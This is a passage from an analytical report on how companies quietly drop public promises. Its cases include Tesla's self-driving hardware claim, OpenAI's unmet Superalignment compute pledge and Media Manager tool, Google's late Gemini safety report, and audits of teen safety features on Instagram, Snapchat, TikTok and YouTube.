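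Ford and GM both missed their dates for the promised rollouts. It is less clear whether either company told the public, and neither withdrawal became as well known as Toyota's. Confirming that neither company announced its withdrawal would require searching years of interviews, dealer notices and letters to regulators, so for now both are only suspected cases of quiet abandonment.

All three companies could plausibly blame the FCC. Since 1999 the agency had reserved 75 megahertz of spectrum for communication between vehicles and with roadside equipment. In November 2020 it gave 45 megahertz of that to Wi-Fi and similar uses. It kept the other 30 for the newer, cellular technology and decided to phase out the older kind.

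The FCC's decision explains more for some carmakers than for others. Toyota paused its plan eight months before the FCC formally proposed the change and 19 months before the vote, so the vote was not the cause, although Toyota did cite the threat to the band. GM's existing system used the older technology, which the FCC was now ending, and that alone could have stopped a plan for 2023. Ford had backed the technology that the FCC preferred, but the final rules for it didn't arrive until November 2024. That delay explains Ford's missed 2022 date well, but it is a weaker explanation for the period after April 2023, when the FCC gave a group of applicants that included Ford permission to start early.

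A regulator's decision can justify dropping a promise, but not keeping quiet about it. Under the previous section's model, a company should be more willing to speak when the cause is external, because blaming the FCC would have done Ford or GM very little harm. If they did stay silent, it was more likely because nobody at either company thought an announcement was due.

### Tesla's claim about its hardware

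In October 2016 Tesla announced that every car it was building had the hardware for full self-driving, at a level of safety substantially greater than a human driver's. Unlike Volvo, Tesla was promising that only the software was missing, and buyers could pay thousands of dollars for it in advance.

Self-driving, which Tesla has been delaying for a decade, is mostly a convenience, though Tesla also made a safety claim for it. In the same announcement, Tesla disclosed that cars with the new hardware would temporarily lack some features that older Teslas had, including automatic emergency braking, which twenty carmakers had pledged that March to make standard. This delay attracted less attention, although it plainly concerned safety. Tesla began switching the braking on within months, in spring 2017, at about the time that Consumer Reports marked the cars down for not having it.

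Tesla has replaced the system's central computer more than once. In 2019 it introduced Hardware 3, which it fitted free to older cars whose owners had paid for self-driving. In 2023 it began building cars with Hardware 4. On a call with investors in January 2025, its chief executive, Elon Musk, conceded that Hardware 3 would also need replacing for customers who had bought the self-driving package. The news again came out through a channel meant for investors, and Musk's promise was narrower than the original statement, which had covered every car, not only those whose owners had paid extra.

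In 2024 Tesla also began calling the product "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", meaning that drivers must keep watching the road. By that August the 2016 announcement had disappeared from its website. Companies delete old posts for many reasons, so the deletion is weak evidence of intent, but it removed the clearest statement of what early buyers had been told.

Owners of the older hardware were still waiting in July 2026. Electrek's editor, Fred Lambert, wrote in a report on Volvo's payments that Musk had been putting off compensating them for years and should follow Volvo's example. Musk had presented the same news as proof that cars don't need lidar.

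In July 2022 California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which licenses carmakers and dealers in the state, accused Tesla of misleading customers by advertising its cars with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", because the cars could not drive themselves. An administrative judge agreed after a hearing in 2025. That December the department adopted the judge's finding but postponed a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licence to sell cars, to give the company time to correct its marketing. In February 2026 the department announced that Tesla had done so and that there would be no suspension.

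The case made Tesla's language more accurate for future buyers. It did nothing for someone who bought a car in 2017 relying on the earlier statement, because the department objected to what Tesla called its product and had not asked it to supply the missing capability. Volvo's customers were promised less, waited less time and, at least in Norway, received a cheque.

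## AI labs: promised computing power, tools and reports

AI companies promise to deliver things as well as to follow rules, but some of the things they promise stay inside the company. Outsiders can tell whether a company has released a tool or published a report, just as they can see whether a new Volvo has a lidar on its roof. They cannot see how the company divides computing power among its own researchers.

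### OpenAI's 20% of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. In its announcement, *Introducing Superalignment*, the company promised to spend "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" on the problem. Compute means processing time on the specialised chips that train and run AI models. The research plan depended on it because OpenAI wanted to build an AI researcher about as capable as a human and then run it at enormous scale.

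The words "secured to date" tied the promise to the computing power OpenAI had in July 2023, so the promised amount would shrink as a share of the company's total as it bought more chips. Many people missed this. The South China Morning Post left out "to date", so its readers could easily have thought the promise covered chips that OpenAI had yet to buy. Jan Leike, who led the team with OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever, tweeted that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

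The schedule was just as unclear. In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, a Fortune article, Kahn (2024) quoted someone familiar with the team who said OpenAI never told the team how to calculate the 20%. That person gave three possible readings, which the table applies to an imaginary company whose chips could do 100 units of work a year in July 2023.

| Reading | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
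|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| 5% every year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Most of it in the last year | 2 | 2 | 2 | 14 | 20 |

Under the most generous reading, the research would get four times as much compute as under either of the others, but even that could become a small share of the total. If OpenAI doubled its capacity every year, it would have 800 units in the fourth year, and 20 units would be 2.5% of that. If the pledge allowed most of the compute to come in the last year, OpenAI could give the research very little until July 2026 and still keep its promise by July 2027.

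OpenAI also did not make clear who would get the compute. It called the new team its "chief basic research bet" but said it expected many teams to contribute. But the announcement opened by introducing the team and the 20% in a single sentence, so readers could naturally conclude that the 20% was for the team.

#### What insiders told Fortune

Kahn's article came out on 21 May 2024, days after Sutskever and Leike had left and OpenAI had disbanded the team. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work said it had never received anything close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and researchers could request more between budgets. The sources said that OpenAI's leaders routinely refused the team's requests, and that Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was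 also involved in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not reply to Fortune.

The sources disagreed about when the compute shortage began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, and then took him back. Sutskever had voted to fire Altman and never returned to work, which left the team without the one member who had enough influence to win arguments over compute. Another source said the team had been short from the start. If so, OpenAI adopted the pledge but never put it into practice, which is decoupling. If the shortage came mainly after November, OpenAI may have meant the promise when it made it, but failed to keep it once Sutskever was no longer there to argue for the team.

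This is good evidence that the team was short of computing power. The sources described how the refusals worked and who made them, and Leike wrote publicly under his own name that the team was sometimes "struggling for compute". But researchers nearly always want more chips, and Fortune published no budget figures. The shortage also doesn't prove that OpenAI spent too little on the problem as a whole, since other teams might have been working on it. It would be odd, though, if OpenAI had underfunded its chief research bet while funding the same research generously elsewhere.

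#### OpenAI's reply to the senators

OpenAI moved the team's remaining staff of about 25 to other jobs. Goldman (2024) relayed a Bloomberg report that the company would fold the work into its broader research. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to Leike by describing an approach that put more weight on testing models under development and less on theories about controlling future ones. That is a respectable approach to safety research, but it differs from the programme OpenAI had announced. Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024) reported that nearly half of the staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI as capable as a person) had left by August.

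That summer, five US senators wrote to OpenAI to ask what steps it was taking to devote "20 percent of its computing resources" to safety research and, if it was not doing so, what percentage it was devoting (Office of Senator Brian Schatz). OpenAI replied on 31 July that it would keep its promise to devote 20% of its computing power to safety-related research over multiple years (BNN Bloomberg, 2024). It added that the computing power had always been meant for safety work across the company, not for one team, but did not say how much it had used so far.

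OpenAI was right that the original text mentioned many teams, but the company had promised the compute for "superintelligence alignment", which is much narrower than "safety". In 2023 OpenAI said the new team's work was in addition to its existing efforts to make products such as ChatGPT safer. If those efforts count towards the 20%, OpenAI could reach the target without devoting any extra compute to superintelligence alignment.

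The case is therefore hard to classify. If the promise meant giving the team a fifth of the July 2023 compute every year, OpenAI had quietly abandoned it by May 2024. On the loosest reading, OpenAI still has until July 2027 to keep it. Outsiders will be able to tell then whether it did only if OpenAI publishes how much compute it used and for what.

#### What insiders can and cannot establish

Kahn's sources stayed anonymous because they feared for their jobs or for the shares they had earned. Departing staff had to sign agreements not to criticise OpenAI, and the company could take back their shares if they did, or even if they admitted that the clause existed. Altman said he hadn't known about the provision on shares, called it embarrassing and said OpenAI had never used it. In June 2024 employees published an open letter asking AI companies to free them from such agreements so that they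 could warn the public. Senator Chuck Grassley then wrote to OpenAI that its agreements might be keeping staff from making legally protected disclosures to regulators. In its reply to the other senators, OpenAI pledged not to enforce the non-disparagement terms.

Agreements like these lower the chance of detection. Suppose that each of 25 team members has a 2% chance of talking to a reporter in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one talks is 1 − 0.98²⁵, or about 40%. If the fear of losing shares halves each person's chance to 1%, this falls to about 22%. In the earlier model, a company admits to dropping a promise only if the chance of detection is above one in three, so in this example the agreements would lead it to stay silent instead. In practice, people don't decide independently, and several may talk in the same week when a team breaks up, as seems to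 have happened here.

In June 2025 two watchdog groups released "The OpenAI Files", a collection based on legal documents, press coverage and insider accounts (Fortune, 2025). It is useful to have this material in one place, but an employee's account can look better supported than it is when a magazine and then a watchdog repeat it.

In May 2026 Rosie Campbell, a former member of OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing the company of abandoning its charitable mission. She said that OpenAI had become more focused on products, and that at the end of 2024 it told her team it was being dissolved. The Mendocino Voice's report on her testimony (2026) places the end of Superalignment at about the same time, some seven months later than Fortune did. Either Campbell or the reporter probably conflated the two closures, and the articles from May 2024 are the better guide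 to the date. The jury rejected Musk's suit (Tabios, 2026), but the case did not depend on whether OpenAI had kept the computing pledge.

### Media Manager

On 7 May 2024, two weeks before Kahn's article, OpenAI made a promise that was much easier to check, because it named the people it would protect and gave a target date. OpenAI said it was developing Media Manager, a tool to let writers, artists and other owners of creative work tell the company what they owned and whether it could use the work to train its models. "Our goal is to have the tool in place by 2025", OpenAI's *Our approach to data and AI* (2024) said. The tool was meant to safeguard creators' rights and income, not anyone's physical safety.

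Website owners could already add an instruction telling OpenAI's software not to collect their pages, but that didn't help an illustrator whose drawings other people had copied onto sites the illustrator didn't control. Media Manager was supposed to recognise a creator's text, images, audio and video wherever they appeared. OpenAI said this would take "cutting-edge machine learning research".

Some creators disliked the plan from the start. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI is touting a new plan to protect creator works*, quoted a musician's complaint that an opt-out did nothing about the work OpenAI had already collected. An opt-out also leaves the effort to creators, who have to know the tool exists and register all their work with it.

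OpenAI's goal of releasing the tool "by 2025" could mean before the year began or before it ended, and VentureBeat told its readers to expect it "in 2025". OpenAI missed both dates. In January 2025, BGR's *It's 2025 And OpenAI's AI Tool To Protect Creators Is Still Missing* (2025) pointed out that the tool had not arrived. That autumn, OpenAI released Sora 2, a video generator whose users were posting many videos of other companies' characters online. A few days later The Decoder, a technology news site, noted that the tool for creators still hadn't launched. In July 2026, the original announcement was still on OpenAI's website, and it still described the tool as under development and gave 2025 as the goal.

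OpenAI has left its old post unedited, whereas Apple deleted its promise. Leaving the post up does not renew the promise, and OpenAI may simply have moved on. No public withdrawal has come to light, so Media Manager looks quietly abandoned, though OpenAI may have told some creators privately. In OpenAI's favour, it had called the date a goal and had been frank about the difficulty of the research.

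After the complaints about Sora 2, Altman discussed letting rights holders opt in to having their characters appear in videos and share the revenue. This would cover only what users generate, so it would not replace Media Manager, which was meant to control what OpenAI trains on. A photographer with no famous characters would gain nothing from the opt-in.

OpenAI may have announced the tool to soften demands for stricter rules, since newspapers and authors were suing it over training data at the time. It also maintained that the law already allowed such training, so it had little legal reason to finish an expensive tool that would reduce its own supply of data. These motives fit the theories of why companies drop promises, but over-optimism about a hard technical problem explains the same facts, and nobody from inside the company has said on the record which it was.

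### The late safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, on 25 March 2025 without a safety report. Under the White House commitments of 2023, Google had promised to publish a report, including the safety tests it had run, on every significant new model it released to the public. The commitments set no deadline, but a report is most useful when the public starts using the model.

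When reporters asked about the report in early April, Google said that the release was experimental, that it had already done the safety testing, and that it would publish the report once the model became generally available. The experimental label meant little to users, because paying subscribers had the model from the first day and everyone else got it within a week.

On 16 April, 22 days after releasing the model, Google published a six-page model card, a document describing a model and its tests. Critics said it had too little detail to show how dangerous the model might be. Google published a fuller version on 28 April. It was still ahead of its own timetable, because the model did not become generally available until June.

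In August 2025 sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. They wanted firm dates for future reports and a clear definition of when a model counts as deployed. Google replied that it was meeting its public commitments, including those from Seoul, and that its models went through rigorous checks, some by outside testers such as the UK's AI Security Institute. The reply addressed whether Google had tested the model, which was not the main complaint. Testing may still make a model safer if the results are published a month late, but outsiders can't use those results to decide whether to trust the model in the meantime.

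Google delayed the Gemini 2.5 Pro report but did not abandon it. When asked, the company gave a reason and said the report was coming, then published it. A count of missing reports would still have included Gemini 2.5 Pro on 10 April, but not in May.

### Deadlines that a reporter can check

A reporter could discover that Google's report and OpenAI's tool were missing by checking the original announcements against the date, without a source inside either company. In the same way, outsiders found that xAI, Musk's AI company, had missed its own deadline for a final safety framework. OpenAI's computing pledge also had an end date, July 2027, but outsiders will not be able to tell then whether the company kept it unless OpenAI opens its accounts or another employee talks.

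Companies have also kept promises of this kind. Google published the model card for Gemini 3 Pro the same day it released the model in November 2025. OpenAI promised parental controls for ChatGPT on 2 September 2025, a week after the parents of a teenager who had died by suicide sued the company. It said the controls would arrive within a month and released them on 29 September. They cost far less than a fifth of a company's computing power and needed no research breakthrough. OpenAI was also under intense public pressure, so it is unclear whether the deadline, the low cost or the lawsuit contributed most to their release.

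OpenAI said that same September that it was building a system to estimate which ChatGPT users were under 18. It gave no release date, but began a wide release in January 2026. Media Manager, which did have a release date, was never released. A deadline is evidently neither necessary for delivery nor a guarantee of it, but without one, a reporter would have had no particular day on which to ask OpenAI about the age system.

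## Social media: testing whether advertised safety tools exist

It is easy to tell that OpenAI never released Media Manager, because a release would have made news. Social media companies' promises are harder to check. The companies have released dozens of safety tools, but inside apps that look different to every user. Many of these tools appear only in specific situations, such as when someone types an insult or a stranger sends a message, so a parent could search a teenager's phone without learning whether a promised warning still exists.

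In scenario testing, researchers use test accounts to act out realistic situations and see whether an advertised feature works. Security engineers already test software this way, and crash tests do much the same for cars.

### From press release to test account

*Teen Accounts, Broken Promises*, a report released by the American children's charity Fairplay and several partners in September 2025, explains the method in detail. The testers used announcements by Meta, Instagram's owner, to write a scenario for each safety tool they could check from inside the app. They set up teen accounts with the default settings, supervising accounts to play the parent, and other accounts, some adult and some teenage, to play strangers and bullies. They acted out each scenario, recorded the screen and compared the result with what Meta had said would happen. They tested the teen accounts as soon as they had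 created them and again two weeks later.

One scenario tested Meta's March 2021 promise that adults could not start private chats with teenagers they weren't connected to. In March 2025 an adult test account started one by replying to a teen's Story, a post that lasts for a day. Meta had fixed the flaw by April, but it didn't delete the conversations that the test accounts had already started or warn the teen accounts about them.

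A scenario test can show that an adult stranger can reach a teenager, but not how often this happens to real teenagers. Fairplay makes no claim about frequency.

### Counting what had gone from Instagram

Meta's website had a list of 53 tools and resources for teenagers and parents. The testers checked 47 of them. They left out two because a test would have meant uploading harmful material, and four because they weren't mainly about safety. They gave each of the 47 a colour:

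| Area | Red | Yellow | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted contact and bullying | 13 | 6 | 5 |
| Sensitive content | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Time spent on the app | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| Age checks, Teen Accounts and parental controls | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 30 | 9 | 8 |

A tool was rated red if Meta had removed it, or if a teenager could get around it by accident or with less than three minutes' effort. Yellow tools worked but had a serious limitation, such as requiring users to find them and switch them on first. Green tools worked well.

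The red rating therefore covers both tools that no longer exist and tools that work poorly. A spelling mistake can defeat the search filter, for example, but Meta has not dropped it. Counting all 30 red ratings as abandoned promises would greatly overstate how many were abandoned.

Fairplay lists the result for each tool in an appendix, which makes a separate count possible. Five tools had gone, changed or never turned up:

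| Tool | Announced | What the testers found |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous reports about a user who may be struggling with mental health | December 2016 | Removed |
| Anonymous reports of possible self-injury during live video | September 2017 | Removed |
| Hiding the like and view counts on a post | May 2021 | Users could hide likes or shares, but no longer views |
| "Take a Break" reminders | December 2021 | No reminders, and no such option in the settings |
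| Prompts to update privacy settings with one tap | January 2024 | No one-tap setting exists |

The testers could not trigger six other tools in any round. Five were prompts or warnings, such as a message telling a teenager to close the app late at night, and the sixth was a filter for offensive message requests.

Meta had removed two of the 47 tools, and apparently a third. Counting the altered tool and the absent one brings the total to five, or 11%, and counting the six that the testers could not trigger brings it to 11, or 23%. Both figures are far below the 64% of tools that received a red rating.

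Fairplay counts nine tools that appear to have been discontinued, which matches the three that were removed plus the six that never appeared. It counts another 20 that were easy to evade. The total of 29 is one short of the 30 red ratings, perhaps because the view-count setting fits neither group.

The percentages are also rough because Meta's list consisted of press releases, some of which overlap. One of the 47 entries only extended Teen Accounts, Instagram's automatic restrictions for under-18s, to the European Union. Two others concern who may message a teenager, and the testers recorded the same March flaw under each.

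#### The tools that stayed on the list

Meta's list did not mark which tools had been discontinued. A parent reading it in summer 2025 would have thought that a teenager could still turn on "Take a Break". Apple took its promise off the page before it had cancelled the plan. Meta seems to have left its promise up after dropping the tool, which is worse for parents because they may rely on a protection that isn't there.

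The clearest case of quiet abandonment is Instagram's option to hide view counts. Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, had presented the project to hide likes as a way to make people feel less pressure. According to Fairplay, Meta later replaced the option to hide views with one to hide shares, without announcing the change. Hiding shares doesn't help a teenager who worries about how many people watched a video. The testers thought the loss mattered because they had seen young children's videos draw far more views when the children behaved in riskier ways, and other children can see those counts and copy the behavior.

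Meta replied that it had merged some of the tools into others. That may be true of "Take a Break", which reminded users to stop after a period they had chosen. Under Teen Accounts, Instagram reminds teenagers to leave the app after 60 minutes in a day. This reminder could fairly count as a replacement because it addresses the same harm for the same people and is on by default, although a teenager can dismiss it for the day. The anonymous self-harm reports are harder to judge. An ordinary report might now serve the same purpose, but only if Instagram still offers help to the person someone is worried about. If Meta did merge these tools, it could have said so briefly on the list.

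Meta also objected to the whole report, saying that it "repeatedly misrepresents our efforts to empower parents and protect teens", as quoted in Value The Markets' *Instagram's 'deliberate design choices' make it unsafe for teens despite Meta promises*. The company said that teenagers with the new protections saw less sensitive content, had less unwanted contact and spent less time on Instagram at night. These claims are about averages and could be true even if several tools had vanished.

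#### Who ran the tests

Several of the people behind the report were campaigning against Meta. Arturo Béjar ran the first round of tests in March 2025. He had led safety engineering at Facebook until 2015, returned as a consultant and later become a whistleblower. Bereaved parents lead or founded two of the partner organisations, the Molly Rose Foundation and ParentsSOS. Heat Initiative, which had pressed Apple to detect abuse images, supported the work. The campaigners used the results to argue for the Kids Online Safety Act, a bill in the US Congress that Meta had lobbied against.

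Researchers from Cybersecurity for Democracy, a project at New York University and Northeastern University, worked with Béjar on the second round of tests in June and July. They did not help write the political recommendations.

The campaigners' interest matters most where a result depends on judgement, such as whether a filter is "trivial" to evade. It matters much less for the missing tools, since anyone with a teenager's account can look for "Take a Break" in the settings. The testers were also lenient at least once. They gave a green rating to a dashboard that shows time spent on the app, even though users have to turn it on and the testers' own rules reserved green for tools that are on by default.

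### Four platforms in 2026

Laura Edelson, a computer scientist who co-directs Cybersecurity for Democracy, then led a larger test. It covered Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube and ran from December 2025 to June 2026, again with support from Heat Initiative, according to i24NEWS's *Can you actually keep your kids safe online* (2026). The researchers checked whether each feature works as described and whether a child can realistically use it, two criteria they set out in the Social Science Research Council's *Broken, Buried, or Missing*. Of the 86 features, 35 met both criteria and 51 did not.

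Northeastern University's *Most social media child safety features fail the test, Northeastern research finds* breaks the failures down:

- *Missing (9).* The researchers could not trigger the feature, even by following the company's own description.
- *Broken (34).* The feature existed but failed at its purpose or was trivial to get around. Twelve of these were also buried.
- *Only buried (8).* The feature worked, but it lay under layers of settings or was too hard for an average child to set up.

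This improves on the red rating because it separates missing features from poorly designed ones. Only the nine missing features, about 10% of the total, could be broken promises. A tool that is hard to find still exists, so the company has technically kept its promise, even though the tool doesn't help a child who never finds it.

Press accounts of the platform figures conflict. A graph in the Northeastern University article gives 20 failures for Instagram and 10 for YouTube, but the four platforms then add up to only 50. The percentages in a CNN report by Duffy, in *More than half of social media child safety features aren’t working*, imply 19 and 12, which do add up to 51:

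| Platform | Features tested | Failed | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snapchat | 11 | 8 | 73% |
| Instagram | 29 | 19 | 66% |
| YouTube | 22 | 12 | 55% |
| TikTok | 24 | 12 | 50% |

Instagram's 66% failure rate is not directly comparable with the 64% of a year earlier, because the 2026 study left out parental controls, used a different list of features and counted hard-to-find tools as failures. Snapchat's rate is based on only 11 features, so one more success would have lowered it by nine points.

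#### Which tools failed

One in three of the tools meant to cut the time people spend on an app succeeded, compared with 41% of all the tools. If companies let safeguards lapse when the safeguards cost them money, these tools should do worst, because companies sell that time to advertisers. The difference is small, so it is only weak evidence that money is the cause. Every tool against bullying failed, on all four platforms, even though a prompt that asks someone to reconsider an insult barely reduces the time people spend on the app.

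The bullying tools may have failed because abusive language is hard to detect. Many safety features compare what a user types with a list of forbidden words, which can miss misspellings, slang and other languages. Edelson told Northeastern University that the safest defaults worked very well, as did removing a risky service from the youngest users. Neither approach requires software to recognise an insult. For example, Instagram makes new teen accounts private automatically, and TikTok gives children under 13 a version without search or messaging.

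Anneke Buffone, a psychologist who worked at Meta until January 2026, offered another explanation. She said social media companies invested too little in their safety teams, leaving staff stretched too thin to fix problems fully. Her account appears in The Star's *Many child safety features on social apps don’t work, report finds* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article. Buffone now runs a youth safety nonprofit, so she has a stake in the issue. The neglect she describes can disable a safety tool without anyone deciding to drop it. For example, an unmaintained tool can stop working when someone redesigns the screen around it.

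#### What the companies answered

Meta called the report "fundamentally flawed" and said that it mostly misrepresented Meta's features or gave no evidence, Duffy reported. TikTok said that an internal review had confirmed its features were working. YouTube pointed to its parental controls and said that 84% of parents felt more confident after using its supervised accounts. But the researchers hadn't tested parental controls, and a parent's confidence in a tool isn't evidence that it works.

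Snap, which owns Snapchat, said that many of the findings came from people deliberately getting around its protections, which typical users don't do. That objection is fair for some of the tests but weaker for others. In 2023, Snap said that teenagers would need several mutual friends with someone before they could appear in that person's search results or friend suggestions. The researchers could still find teen accounts from adult accounts by searching for a username, and Snapchat often suggested strangers to teen accounts. Snap may never have meant the rule to cover people who already know a username, but it didn't mention that exception in its announcement, and users receive friend suggestions without bypassing anything.

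The New York Times repeated many of the tests, according to its article in The Star, and got the same results on Snapchat nearly a month after the researchers had told Snap about them. This is the best independent check on either set of tests, since both sets had the same lead researcher and sponsor. The newspaper also found that by late June, TikTok no longer suggested harmful search terms to a teen account that had looked for material on eating disorders. After a few searches about dieting, though, the account's suggested content still filled up with posts celebrating extreme thinness.

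All four companies were facing lawsuits over harm to young people, so they had good reason to choose their words with care.

### When a missing tool may still exist

Meta's most useful objection was that the researchers' tests may not have triggered the features they reported missing. Instagram has a prompt that asks people to rethink a hurtful comment, but the researchers could not make it appear between two teen accounts. Meta told CNN that the prompt is not designed to appear when the two people follow each other. It also suggested that the researchers saw no warning screens over sensitive posts because their feeds may not have contained any.

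The first of these explanations could also account for a failure in the 2025 tests. The testers typed an insult that Meta had used as an example when it announced the prompt in 2019, but the prompt didn't appear. If the two accounts followed each other, the prompt may have been working as Meta designed it. But then it wouldn't protect a victim from a classmate they follow back, and parents who read the announcement might well have had classmates in mind.

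Outsiders often can't know what should trigger a tool, because companies don't publish the conditions. *Analyzing Social Media Claims regarding Youth Online Safety Features* (Ma, Geissler and colleagues, 2025) examines how the companies behind the same four platforms describe their tools. The team collected press releases and help pages from 2019 to 2024, kept those about young people, safety and a technical feature, and followed the links to related pages, which gave them 352 texts. Two researchers recorded every safety feature the texts mentioned and looked for recurring problems in the wording.

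The first problem was establishing whether a feature existed. In 2024 Meta said at different points that it was planning, testing and rolling out a tool to protect people from nude images in messages. It described the tool as "rolling out globally", but said on another page that it might not be available in the reader's location. Announcements like these are hard to check, because a tester in Boston who can't find the tool can't tell whether Meta dropped it or never released it there.

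Testers can also miss a tool by chance if a company has released it to only some accounts. Suppose a company is trialing a prompt on one account in five. With three independently chosen test accounts, testers would miss the prompt about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51). With ten, they would miss it about 11% of the time. They would miss it more often if only a particular kind of post triggered it.

Ma and colleagues also found companies changing their rules without saying so. In 2021 TikTok made accounts private by default for users aged 13 to 15. By 2025 it said this default applied to everyone under 18, without mentioning that this was new. Meta's age range went from "16 and under" in 2023 to "under 18" in 2024, and the company did not fully disclose the change. Both changes extended protection to older teenagers. Because a silent change can be an improvement, anyone counting them has to check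 whether each one strengthened or weakened protection.

The companies rarely gave evidence that their tools worked. YouTube, for example, said a new system would detect and remove twice as many individual predatory comments, but gave no starting figure, so nobody could tell later whether it had kept that promise.

This study shows how companies describe their features, but the researchers did not test any of them. They looked for problems and used their own judgement to decide what counted as unclear, so their examples are good evidence that a practice occurs but not of how common it is. Lexie Matsumoto, who worked on the 2026 tests, described the same lack of clarity in a New York Times article that The Star reprinted. She said companies would write that they "make it difficult" for something bad to happen without ever describing how.

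### Facebook's political groups

Testing with a panel of real users avoids the complaint that test accounts don't behave like typical people. In October 2020, days before the American presidential election, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told a Senate committee that the company had stopped recommending political groups to its users. A spokesperson called the measure temporary.

The Markup, a nonprofit newsroom that investigates technology companies, was already paying a national panel of Facebook users to install software that recorded what Facebook showed them. In January 2021 it reported that Facebook had kept recommending political groups to the panel through December, especially to people who had voted for Donald Trump. Later that month Zuckerberg told investors that Facebook would keep political groups out of its recommendations worldwide for the long term. When Senator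 Edward Markey asked about The Markup's findings, Facebook blamed technical problems. In June The Markup reported that Facebook was still recommending political groups to its panel.

Facebook repeated this promise in public after the first report, so it had not quietly abandoned it. Either it was trying and failing, or it put little effort into carrying out the policy, and the panel's recordings can't show which. Facebook's filter may have blocked thousands of political groups, but the recordings would show only the ones it missed. The reporters also had to decide for themselves which groups were political, and Facebook might have classified some of them differently.

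Still, this evidence is hard to dismiss as artificial, because nobody on the panel was trying to defeat a safeguard. The reporters knew roughly how each member had voted, so they could compare groups of people as well as individual screens. When Zuckerberg made his statement, they could also look back through recordings they already had, whereas a researcher with test accounts has to think of the right question before collecting the data.

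Recording children's accounts in this way would be much harder to justify, since the software would also capture their private lives. Child safety researchers will usually have to make do with test accounts, and perhaps a survey of what teenagers have seen.

### Narrowing down the date

Meta announced "Take a Break" in December 2021, and the tool was absent by July 2025, so it could have disappeared at any point in those 43 months. For the first kind of anonymous self-harm report, the equivalent period is more than eight years. These periods are too long to show whether Meta dropped a tool after public attention faded, during a round of job cuts or in an ordinary redesign.

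Testing more often would show more precisely when safety tools change or disappear. The flaw that let adults message teenagers was there in March 2025 and gone by April, so the date of the repair is known to within weeks. A tester who came back every three months could date any removal to within three months. Repeated tests also catch false alarms. In March 2025 the Fairplay testers could not trigger Instagram's warning about hurtful photo captions, but it appeared in July, so someone who had tested only in March would have reported it missing.

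Recounting a platform's tools after a few years takes less work than testing them, but it can miss removals. *Empowered or overwhelmed* (2026), by the British organisation Parent Zone, repeated a count from three years earlier. It found many more tools for young users and parents on the platforms it examined, and they were quicker to find and turn on. It took this as a sign that companies were responding to the UK's Online Safety Act. This is progress, and evidence against the idea that safety tools are simply vanishing. But if a platform with 40 tools drops four and adds ten, the total rises to 46, and readers will notice the four removals only if they check the old list.

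Companies that add more tools may also be leaving more of the work to families. LSE's *More work needed for regulation to drive systemic change* (2026) reports that Meta, Google, TikTok and Snapchat have moved from default protections towards tools such as parental controls. Edelson's results suggest this is the wrong direction, since safe defaults were among the measures that worked best. A scenario test could easily miss the shift, because every tool it checks might pass.

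Finding out when a tool was removed usually requires a second kind of evidence, such as dated copies of help pages and announcements, which often change when an app does. Outsiders can also use these copies to follow a change such as the end of Instagram's encrypted messages. The reason for a removal may not be public.

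## Unannounced edits to web pages and policies

Version comparison means comparing saved copies of a document or web page to find what a company added or removed. It can date an edit to within days or even hours, much more precisely than the tests on Instagram could date the loss of a tool. But it shows only changes in text, and a company can change its wording without changing what it does, or the reverse.

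### How version comparison works

Open Terms Archive's *Main concepts* explains how the free software project tracks the policies of online services. A contributor writes a short file that gives a page's address and identifies the part of the page that contains the policy. The software downloads the page several times a day and keeps every copy. It then removes menus, footers and cookie banners, along with any advertisements and pictures inside the policy. It ignores details that change constantly, such as tracking codes in links. If the remaining text differs from the last version, the software records a new one.

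Without the filters, a real edit would be very hard to find. Software that checks a page three times a day makes about 1,100 copies a year, and if the page contained a new tracking code each time, every copy would look edited. But a badly written filter can hide a real edit, so the project keeps the original downloads. Contributors can correct the filter later and run it again on the old copies.

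To compare two versions, a program typically looks for the longest series of words that both contain in the same order. It marks any other word in the old version as deleted and any other word in the new version as added. Open Terms Archive shows deletions in red.

A person then has to judge what the edit means, because added words can weaken a promise and deleted words may not change it. If a company promises "we will not share your location" and later adds "without your consent", the promise is weaker even though the company deleted nothing. If the company moves a paragraph to another page, the program will mark it as deleted although the promise still stands.

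The last step is to ask the company. It may point to a replacement, admit a mistake or give a reason. Its answer also puts on record whether the company still stands by the old promise.

### Who keeps the copies

The largest collection on Open Terms Archive's website covers 322 services, with documents that volunteers added or imported from an older archive. This monitoring depends on people staying interested. A law school project began a collection for generative AI services in September 2023, and volunteers later took it over. It covered 48 services and checked them twice a day, but Open Terms Archive's *Generative AI Contrib* page lists 1 December 2025 as the end date for tracking.

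The Midas Project, one of the two watchdog groups behind "The OpenAI Files", focuses on AI companies. According to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, the group's Watchtower dashboard lists changes to the companies' safety policies, including revisions of safety frameworks, and cases in which the group believes companies broke their own rules. The group campaigns for stricter rules, so its verdicts are those of an advocate, but readers can check its claims about wording against the saved pages.

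Reporters mostly find these edits with the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's public library of saved web pages. They can look up old copies after a tip, so they don't have to know in advance which page will matter. However, the Archive saves pages at irregular intervals, so a reporter may only be able to date an edit to within a week or a month.

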